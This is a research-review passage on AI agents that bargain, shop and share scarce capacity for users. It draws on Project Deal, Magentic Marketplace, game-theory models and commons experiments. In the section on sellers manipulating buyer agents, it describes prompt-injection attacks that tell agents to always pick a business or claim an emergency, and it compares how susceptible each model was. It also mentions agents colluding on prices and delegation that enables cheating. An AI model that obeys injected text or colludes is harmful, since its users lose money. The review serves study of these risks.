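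With one of the two methods, the trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so the untrained buyer typically lost money. False claims were probably not the main cause, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the training showed up mainly in the offers, while the messages stayed bland. A price limit enforced by software outside the model would have protected that buyer where a lie detector would not.

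## Bargaining and buying against other people's agents

How well an agent serves its user depends partly on the agents it meets. The same booking agent might get a good price from a hotel whose agent concedes quickly and a poor one from a hotel with a more capable agent. If the other side can see the user's instructions to her agent, it may also act differently in response.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and nobody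 could intervene or approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. They completed a survey before learning which market was real and how the four differed.

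For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Comparing the same items across markets controls for differences in what people owned. But the estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

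People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because a 17 to 11 split could come from random choices or from a real 60% preference for Opus. They were also ranking whole bundles of goods, so getting the right items may have mattered more to them than the price gap. That gap would have come to about $14 per person, based on the real market's average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each.

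One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had worked out his taste from a short interview, but it didn't know or didn't consider that he had no use for a second one. Asking him first would have prevented the mistake, but the rules didn't allow it.

The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they traded cheap goods with colleagues they would see again. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. A hotel chain dealing with strangers has more money at stake and less reason to be generous.

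### Unequal agents

Other experiments also suggest that a weaker agent costs its user money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated consumer negotiations between agents and found that users lost significant amounts when their agent was less capable than its opponent. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested older GPT and Gemini models and found that they made irrational concessions, especially smaller models such as GPT-4o mini.

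Patience may explain some of the differences. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest concessions of any buyer and got only 24.3% of the gains from trade. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little as a seller and got 72.6%, but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7%.

Slow bargaining can also waste the gains the two sides are dividing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language models with a benchmark of fully rational bargainers in supply-chain negotiations. When the seller made the first offer, the models reached agreement 99.4% of the time and achieved 96.1% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds, twice as many as the benchmark, and only 65.8% of the gains remained after subtracting the cost of delay, compared with 92.9% for the benchmark.

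The final price also depends on who opens and at what price. In the *MERIT* tests, negotiations with Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at an average price of 445 when the seller opened at 550 and 432 when it opened at 520. The average was 423 when the buyer named a price first. Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit from going first, so a hotel agent can't rely on opening first with every model.

Much of a better agent's advantage comes at the other side's expense. Anthropic's estimates imply that an item would sell for only about $0.23 more if both sides used Opus than if both used Haiku. Each person therefore has a reason to pay for the better agent, but if everyone does, the effects on price nearly cancel. Better agents could still benefit both sides by finding worthwhile trades that weaker ones miss, which may partly explain why Opus users made more deals.

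### Magentic Marketplace

Before an agent can bargain well, it has to find the right seller. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied both steps in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for the one they choose. The larger of the two market sizes had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

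Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase is worth V to the customer if it meets every requirement and nothing otherwise, so a customer who pays price P either gains V − P or loses P. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. They compared the customers' total gain with the maximum possible, which is reached when every customer buys from the cheapest suitable business.

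The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller open-weight models. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum when the system gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and look through pages of results. Even then, the proprietary models did better than a rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items, because they could ask about the other features.

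Longer lists of search results led to worse choices. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its performance.

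### The advantage of replying first

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order of proposals mattered. Agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. They report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in some cases, such as when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time.

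Accepting the first offer is sensible if later ones are unlikely to be much better. Suppose the hotel agent has a quote of $195, and the next hotel's quote is equally likely to be anywhere between $160 and $220. Getting that second quote would save the user about $10 on average if she can still take the first room when the second is more expensive. The agent should wait if waiting costs less than $10, including the risk of losing the first room. If waiting for each new quote costs only $2, it should keep looking until it has a quote of about $175 or less.

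An agent that always takes the first quote ignores this calculation. Hotels would then gain more from replying quickly than from cutting their prices, and a hotel with a slower system might lose bookings even if it offered better rooms. The market could address this simply by collecting proposals for a fixed time and delivering them together, although this would not help an agent that always chose the first one on the list.

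Contacting more parties doesn't guarantee a better choice either. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tested an agent selling to several possible buyers. In one test, GPT-5.1 with extensive reasoning talked to 3.8 buyers on average but sold to the one with the highest valuation only 46.5% of the time. Without reasoning, it talked to 1.1 buyers on average and sold to the one with the highest valuation 69.1% of the time, because the highest opening offer usually came from the buyer with the largest budget. A seller agent trained for this task compared offers and waited for the best buyer to bid higher.

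Later studies of AI buyers have tested the order of options in a list, not the order of replies, so it remains unclear whether newer models still favour the first proposal. In the *Magentic Marketplace* tests, the leading models showed almost no preference for a position in the search results. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models choices between real New York hotels and swapped their order. Five models, all of them small, chose the first hotel at least 88% of the time whatever it offered. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards earlier options in AI shopping agents.

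### Sellers who manipulate the buyer's agent

In another set of tests, some businesses in the simulated market put misleading text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, inserting text that looks like an instruction to the agent. In the basic version, they told agents to always choose their business. In the stronger version, they announced an emergency and claimed that competitors were under investigation.

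| Model | Fake awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the strong version in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Shifted some payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and reviews were especially effective | Often redirected all payments |

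These results favour the more capable models, but the attacks were fixed texts written in advance. A real seller could keep rewriting its description until one version worked on the most popular booking agent, and then use it on every customer who had that agent.

Even without manipulation, two capable agents can buy very different things for the same user. In Kireyev's tests, the average price of the chosen hotel ranged from $247 a night for GPT-5.4 to $393 for Phi-4 Mini on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay about $500. The prompts left the trade-off between price and quality to the model, so these figures show how agents choose when users give no guidance. A user who switches to a cheaper model to save on fees could therefore end up paying more for hotels.

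### Strategic delegation

Economists have found that a principal can sometimes gain by choosing an agent whose aims differ from her own. This is called strategic delegation, which means choosing or instructing an agent so that rivals change their behaviour. Thomas Schelling described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone reluctant to carry out a threat can make it believable by handing the decision to a person known to be ruthless.

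Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied this idea to competing firms in 1987. In a simple version, two firms sell the same product, and their managers choose quantities q₁ and q₂. The price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and production costs nothing. Each owner cares only about profit but can tell her manager to act as if every unit sold earned an extra bonus s. With an AI manager, s could be a number in its instructions.

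Both managers see both instructions before they choose. Manager 1 maximises q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂) + s₁q₁, which gives q₁ = (1 + s₁ − q₂)/2. Manager 2 follows the same rule with the subscripts swapped. Solving the two equations together gives:

q₁ = (1 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3

profit of firm 1 = (1 − s₁ − s₂)(1 + 2s₁ − s₂)/9

If neither owner adds a bonus, each firm produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9. If only owner 1 adds one, her best choice is s₁ = 1/4. Her manager then produces 1/2. The other manager expects this and cuts back to 1/4, because producing more would lower the price further. The price falls to 1/4, firm 1 earns 1/8, and firm 2 earns 1/16.

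If both owners choose their bonuses this way, each sets s = 1/5. Each firm then produces 2/5, the price is 1/5, and each earns 2/25. The table shows owner 1's profit.

| | Owner 2 adds no bonus | Owner 2 adds a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 adds no bonus | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |
| Owner 1 adds a bonus | 1/8 = 0.125 | 2/25 = 0.080 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner earns more by making her manager aggressive, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both do it than when neither does. The table uses two bonus sizes because an owner chooses 1/4 when she acts alone, and each chooses 1/5 when both do it. If the bonus were 1/5 throughout, the lone aggressor would earn 0.124 and her rival 0.071, so the dilemma would remain.

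Only the owners lose from this competition, since their customers pay 1/5 instead of 1/3. Fershtman and Judd found that the effect reverses when firms choose prices for somewhat different products. Owners then prefer less aggressive managers, because a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own.

### When an instruction works as a commitment

The aggressive owner gains only because her rival produces less, so the rival has to know about the instruction. Suppose owner 1 secretly sets a bonus of 1/4 while the other firm expects none and produces 1/3. Her manager then produces 11/24, which is too much given the rival's output, and her profit falls from 0.111 to about 0.095.

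She also must not be able to change the instruction secretly. Suppose she announces a bonus of 1/4 and the rival cuts its output to 1/4. If she then secretly withdraws the bonus, her manager produces 3/8 and she earns about 0.141 instead of 0.125. A rival who knows she can do this has no reason to believe the announcement. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that contracts rivals cannot observe generally have no value as commitments, unless hiring an agent changes how the game is played for some other reason, such as the agent's dislike of risk.

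The same conditions apply to bargaining. Suppose a hotel would accept any price above $150, the user would pay up to $260, and their agents would normally settle at $205. If the hotel's agent can verify that the user's agent can't pay more than $170, and that she won't raise the limit, its best option is to accept $170. The user therefore benefits from revealing this binding limit, although revealing that she would pay up to $260 would have helped the hotel. However, if the hotel has also given its agent a verifiable minimum of $230, the agents can't reach a deal and both sides lose.

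Ordinary instructions to an AI agent meet neither condition, because the other side cannot see them and the user can rewrite them at any time. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) treats a seller's prompt as a policy that stays fixed after deployment, but this is a modelling assumption that a rival could not check. A signed credential stating a spending limit would be more convincing if the hotel also knew that the user could not issue another.

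The choice of model may be easier to observe than the wording of a prompt. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models in 38 games and found that their level of cooperation varied by developer and model generation. A company that publicly runs its purchasing on a model with a reputation for never backing down would be doing something like what Schelling described. For the choice to bind the company, it would have to make switching models difficult or visible.

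### Aggressive instructions in practice

Some participants in *Project Deal* asked for friendly bargaining, while others told their agents to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, which was also not significant.

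This does not refute the theory of strategic delegation, which predicts a gain from commitment only when the instructions are fixed and the other side can read them. Participants could not change their instructions during the week, but the agents on the other side could not read them. An agent that sounded tough may have given some clue to its instructions, but any agent can sound tough. The instructions also mostly concerned style, and telling an agent to haggle hard does not make it unable to accept less than a certain price.

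People also chose their own style, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of a dollar or two.

Toughness can even be a disadvantage. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on an international competition in which participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse than warm ones, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. Again, the opponents could see only the agents' messages, so the competition tested the effect of an agent's manner but not the effect of commitment.

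Instructions made more difference in an experiment that Imas, Lee and Misra report in *Agentic Interactions*. People wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained for them as buyers and sellers. Results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person, and who had written the instructions often mattered more than what information the agents had. The writer's gender and personality helped predict the result, although the agents were told neither. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goals "machine fluency".

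Anthropic acknowledges the tension with its own finding. One possible explanation is that Claude interviewed all the participants in *Project Deal* and Anthropic turned their answers into instructions, which would have evened out differences in how well people write prompts. If so, a good interview could protect users who write poor instructions, but it would not help those with a weaker model.

### People who act through programmed agents

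Delegation can also change what people ask for. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people chose or programmed an agent to play a game for them. In bargaining games, people acted more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. In another game, group members contributed money towards a shared target, and everyone risked a loss if the group missed it. Groups reached the target more often when they played through agents.

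Han and colleagues suggest that by programming an agent, people commit themselves to a strategy before play begins and cannot abandon it in anger when somebody else contributes too little. Nobody else needs to see the instructions for this commitment to work. When participants could revise their agents between rounds, they still aimed for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people playing directly did.

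The gains were uneven, and most participants in the group game said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which delegation made people more dishonest, especially when they could get an agent to cheat without explicitly telling it to. A user who would not lie to a hotel about a competitor's price might still tell her agent to "get the lowest price possible" and not ask how it did.

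### Agents that can read each other's instructions

Both owners in the quantity game lose because neither can make her restraint depend on the other's. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) shows that when several people delegate, a good result requires both that each agent serve its own principal well and that the agents be able to cooperate. Both owners can therefore end up worse off even if their managers obey them perfectly.

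Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution for computer programs in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the quantity game, both owners could submit the same instruction: "If the other owner's instruction is identical to this one, add no bonus. Otherwise, add a bonus of 1/5." Each then earns 1/9. An owner who submits anything else faces a rival with a bonus of 1/5 and can earn at most 2/25. Neither owner gains by changing her instruction, so the two instructions form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

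The same device can hurt outsiders. If the matching instruction requires both managers to produce 1/4, the price rises to 1/2 and each owner earns 1/8. Customers then pay more than they would if the owners simply competed for profit. Hotels might keep room prices high in this way if their booking agents could read one another's instructions.

Requiring identical text is also fragile, because one extra space would end the cooperation. Later researchers had each program simulate the other and copy what it would do, instead of comparing text. To stop the two from simulating each other forever, each sometimes cooperates without checking. With language models, even a full copy of the prompt would not be enough to predict what an agent will do, since the same prompt can produce different behaviour in another model or on another run. The other side would also need proof that the agent is using the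 prompt it has disclosed.

When agents can read each other's instructions, threats can become more credible, as well as promises. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* raises this concern about advanced AI systems. For example, the user's maximum of $170 and the hotel's minimum of $230 would each be a good commitment if the other side had not made one.

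### Safe Pareto improvements

Two sides may both want to avoid such a clash but disagree about what settlement is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to the agents' instructions that leave nobody worse off, however the agents would have bargained. In their example, two countries each appoint a commission to decide whether to claim an oil-rich desert. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3.

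The countries could tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and send only a leader to make any claim. If both leaders claim the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1. But this would make claiming more attractive, so the countries also tell their commissions to treat a clash between leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same numbers as before and should make the same choices. The result is the same, except that a clash no longer leads to war.

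Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one. Without this condition, one country could send an army against an unarmed rival. If the commissions would play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would claim the desert a quarter of the time, and they would clash one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these probabilities, because no outcome is worse for either country than the one it replaces.

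The user and the hotel could similarly agree that if their agents' final demands are incompatible, she still gets the room for $205, but that both agents must bargain as if incompatible demands meant no deal. Without the second part, each agent could make extreme demands at no risk.

More recent work widens the range of possible agreements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises whose breach the other players can detect by watching the game, such as a promise never to use a certain action. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the players pay each other. One of its examples is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each player loses 9 in a crash. The scheme replaces every payoff v with v/2 + 2.5, which cuts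 the loss from a crash to 2 and never leaves either player worse off. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements substantially more common than earlier methods did.

All of these schemes assume that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and the scale of the payoffs. This is reasonable for the perfectly rational players of game theory, but less so for language models, whose choices can depend on wording and the order of options. An agent told to treat a $205 booking as a failed deal might not bargain as if it were one. If it bargained more boldly because the fallback was harmless, the hotel could end up worse off than under the original instructions, and the improvement would no longer be safe.

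## Dividing scarce capacity among many agents

An agent can make things worse for other users by seeking the same thing at the same time, even if it never negotiates with their agents. On the evening before a conference, hundreds of booking agents may be searching the same few sites for the same few rooms.

### Three kinds of competition

Some competition is for an item that only one user can have, such as the last room in a hotel. The value users get from it depends on who receives it. If the room goes to someone who values it at $210 when another user values it at $260, the two together get $50 less value than they could have.

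Agents also compete for resources that slow down as they fill, such as booking servers. Everyone can use them, but each request delays the others, and the harm ends when demand drops. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which programs competing to download AI training data took some small code-hosting sites offline. Game theorists call these situations congestion games, because each player's result depends on how many others use the same resource. An outcome is stable if nobody gains by switching alone, though it can still be a bad one. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) credits Robert Rosenthal with showing in 1973 that congestion games always have a stable outcome.

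Finally, agents may share a resource that renews itself but that overuse can destroy, such as the fish in a lake. Booking agents could use up free cancellation in a similar way. Hotels can afford to offer it while guests cancel only a few rooms. If every agent reserves ten rooms and cancels nine, hotels will stop offering it, and they may not bring it back even if the agents later cancel less.

### How loyal agents produce a bad joint result

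Suppose many agents each choose between two booking servers. The first always takes 1 second. The second takes x seconds, where x is the share of agents using it. The example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who discussed a similar choice between two roads in 1920.

A loyal agent chooses the second server, because it never takes longer than 1 second and is faster if anyone uses the first. Every agent reasons this way, so they all use the second server and wait 1 second. If only a share x used it, the average delay would be:

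x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. With an even split, users of the first server still wait 1 second and users of the second wait half a second, so half the users gain and nobody loses. But the split isn't stable, because any agent on the first server could save its user about half a second by switching, and a loyal agent would.

Each agent counts only its own user's delay. The total delay on the second server is x², which rises at a rate of 2x as more agents join. Half of that increase is the newcomer's own wait, and the other half is extra waiting for everyone already there. Once more than half the agents have joined, a newcomer adds more total delay than the 1 second it would add on the first server. But its own wait never exceeds 1 second, so it has no reason to choose the first server. Each agent is already serving its user correctly,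 so making agents more loyal would not change the outcome.

Adding capacity can even worsen congestion, as Dietrich Braess showed for road networks in 1968. In an example from *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), a new link raises travellers' total cost from 300 to 400, although the lowest achievable cost is 300 with or without it. The total rises because each traveller finds the new link worth using, and together they crowd the roads on either side of it.

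### Why information and speed may not help

Suppose half the agents in Pigou's example don't know about the second server. The average delay is then 3/4 of a second. If their developer gives them perfect information about both servers, they all switch to the second one and the average rises to 1 second.

Speed has a similar problem. When agents compete for the last hotel room, a faster agent helps its user only by beating somebody else's agent, and making every agent faster doesn't add any rooms. Agents that check for vacancies every second instead of every minute also send the server sixty times as many requests.

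Shared information can make agents move together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose between two servers, one that could complete six jobs per round and one that could complete two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. The ten it rejected then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents couldn't see the counts, most of those rejected tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

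Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, found something similar with 18 agents choosing routes through a network like Braess's. Agents that saw only their own past choices switched routes less often than agents that saw everyone's, and came closer to the stable outcome predicted by game theory. This makes the agents more predictable, but the stable outcome may be a slow one after a new link opens.

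### Rules for dividing capacity

Reid Smith's Contract Net Protocol, published in 1980, is a classic way of assigning tasks among computers:

1. Announce: a manager describes a task, who may do it, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. Bid: computers that could do the task compare it with other announcements and reply with their relevant capabilities.
3. Award: the manager chooses a bidder, which does the work and reports back.

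A booking agent could announce a search, receive an expected waiting time from each server and award the search to the quickest. Smith designed the protocol for computers working together on one problem, so it assumes that bids are honest. A server that earns a fee per search has a reason to understate its waiting time. Even an honest server can become overloaded if it bids on nine searches with room for only six and wins them all.

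When several agents want the same item, a second-price auction can decide who gets it. Each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder. Let v be the item's value to the user and m the highest bid from anyone else. If her agent wins, she pays m and gains v − m, whatever the agent bid. She therefore wants her agent to win if v is greater than m and lose if v is less than m, and a bid of v achieves this.

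Suppose the room is worth $260 to her. If the best rival bid is $230, a truthful bid gains her $30, while a bid of $220 would lose the room. If the best rival bid is $280, a bid of $300 would win the room for $20 more than it is worth. So her agent doesn't need to predict what others will bid, but it does have to give the auctioneer the $260 figure that it would hide in a negotiation. A hotel running its own auction could invent a rival bid of $259, or use this year's bids to set next year's minimum price.

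When capacity can be split, agents can share it in proportion to their bids. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses one such method, the Kelly mechanism, which sets the price per unit at the total of all bids divided by the capacity. If two agents bid $3 and $1 for 100 searches a minute, the price is 4 cents and they get 75 and 25 searches. If agents take account of their own effect on the price, some value is lost, but the split still achieves at least three-quarters of the greatest possible value.

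A congestion charge makes each agent pay for the delay it causes. In Pigou's example, the right charge for the second server is the money value of half a second. Using that server then costs x + 1/2, which equals the cost of the first server when x = 1/2, so the agents split evenly. But every user bears a total cost of 1 in time and money, as before. The whole gain is the revenue, which averages 1/4 per user. Users benefit only if the operator returns the revenue to them, and sharing it equally lowers each user's cost to 3/4.

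A queue serves whoever arrives first, and a quota limits how much each user can take. Neither requires payment, but a queue favours fast agents, and a quota wastes capacity if some users don't need their share. A user who can register under several names can get around both.

| Rule | Honesty it assumes | Budgets it assumes | What agents disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Net | Bidders describe their capacity truthfully | None | The task and each bidder's capabilities |
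| Second-price auction | The auctioneer invents no bids and bidders don't collude | Everyone can pay what the item is worth to them | The item's full value to the user |
| Congestion charge | The operator measures delays and sets the charge fairly | A dollar matters about equally to everyone | Only which option they choose |
| Queue or quota | Each user has one identity | None | Identity, and in a queue the time of arrival |

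### Auctions and unequal wealth

An auction gives the room to the highest bidder, who may simply be the richest. A user who can hardly walk might be able to offer only $180 for the room next to the venue and lose it to someone who mildly prefers it and can easily afford $300. Congestion charges have the same weakness.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user's agent the same amount of a virtual currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, access to data and priority for urgent tasks. An agent could also earn currency by giving way to another, and spend it later on something that matters more to its user. Bids would then reflect how much a user wants one thing compared with others, rather than how much money she has.

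The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an "envy test" for a fair division, under which nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two users' agents start with 100 credits each, and one buys the last room for 60. The other user has no reason for envy if she would rather have 100 credits than the room and 40 credits. But if both users would spend all 100 on the room, one of them gets nothing and envies the other. *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* (2017) makes the same point about a single item and almost equal budgets. Equal budgets therefore work better over many purchases than for one room.

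Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would have no say. Whoever allocates the resource must also accept the credits. A conference organiser could use them to allocate a block of rooms, but a hotel would want to be paid in dollars. If users could buy credits with dollars, the inequality would return.

### Language models sharing a renewable stock

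Most tests of how language models share a limited resource build on GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If each tries to take 12, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they empty it. They catch 160 tons in total, compared with 600 over a year at 10 each per month.

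Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this and two equivalent problems, one about grazing and one about pollution. GPT-4o did best, keeping the stock alive for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. Most models never kept it alive that long, and the smaller ones often destroyed it in the first month. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

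Agents lasted significantly longer when the prompt explained what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. This suggests that many of them had not worked out the consequences themselves. The problem in Pigou's example is different, because there an agent chooses the crowded server even when it fully understands the consequences.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found further evidence of short-sightedness. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared an energy reserve. Each copy had to maintain its own electricity supply, and the copies could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew itself as fast as they needed energy. When their needs exceeded its maximum renewal rate by 10% or 20%, all three overdrew it, although they could have reduced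 their demand. In the 20% case, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to later rounds, so the agents were serving their own principals badly as well as one another's.

Agents can also set their own quotas. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery write laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round to survive. Rehm ran eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in every condition. The table shows how often the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

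| Sustainable catch per round (the group needs 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5, but averages 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is only suggestive, since it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Catch limits were the most common proposal, and 35% of them passed. When the lake could not feed everyone, a shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, usually with all five agents still in the group.

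Larger groups may find restraint harder to maintain. Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for sharing a stock, some for the good of the group and some for selfish gain. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. On a scale from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best, the population reached 91% in groups of four but 15% in groups of 64, where only 19% of users still chose the group-minded attitude. One agent's restraint does little for a group of 64, but a group of four may by chance contain only restrained agents, and other users can see it prosper. These figures depend on assumptions about how users copy one another, so they show a risk rather than forecast what real users will do.

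### Language models sharing limited capacity

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested capacity that recovers fully each round. In one comparison, four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a unit from a system that could serve two. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in only 31.25% of rounds on average. The runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the experimenters added, so model size may not explain the gap. The overload rate also doesn't count unused capacity, so agents that rarely make requests score well on it.

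In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) reports that the effect of making agents more sophisticated depends on how scarce the resource they share is. In the experiment, seven agents running on very small models shared a resource with capacity for between one and six of them. Groups of varied models that learned from experience caused more overload than the simplest group when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less when it was above. Johnson concludes that cheap, identical software is the better choice when resources are scarce. But the agents in the simplest group decided by coin tosses already weighted to match the capacity, so the result mainly supports using a well-chosen random rule, which has to be set by someone who knows the capacity.

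Ezaki and colleagues tested newer models in a case where the agents also had evidence that the larger of their two servers had recovered from a failure. The official status report was out of date, but nine agents with one attempt left saw a record showing that the larger server had just completed a job. That server could take six more jobs and the smaller one two, so the agents could complete at most eight. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many to the smaller one and completed 4.88 on average.

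When eight agents choose the larger server, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at the smaller one. Some agents could therefore have served their own users better by choosing differently, but all nine had the same prompt and no way to tell which of them should switch. If each had independently chosen the larger server with 74% probability, they would have completed 7.40 jobs on average.

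Ezaki and colleagues then added a different random number to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.38 jobs and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42, while Luna and Haiku still sent almost everything to the larger server. In another test, Sol completed 7.25 jobs when the nine agents had different numbers and 5.12 when they all had the same number, so the benefit came from the differences between agents.

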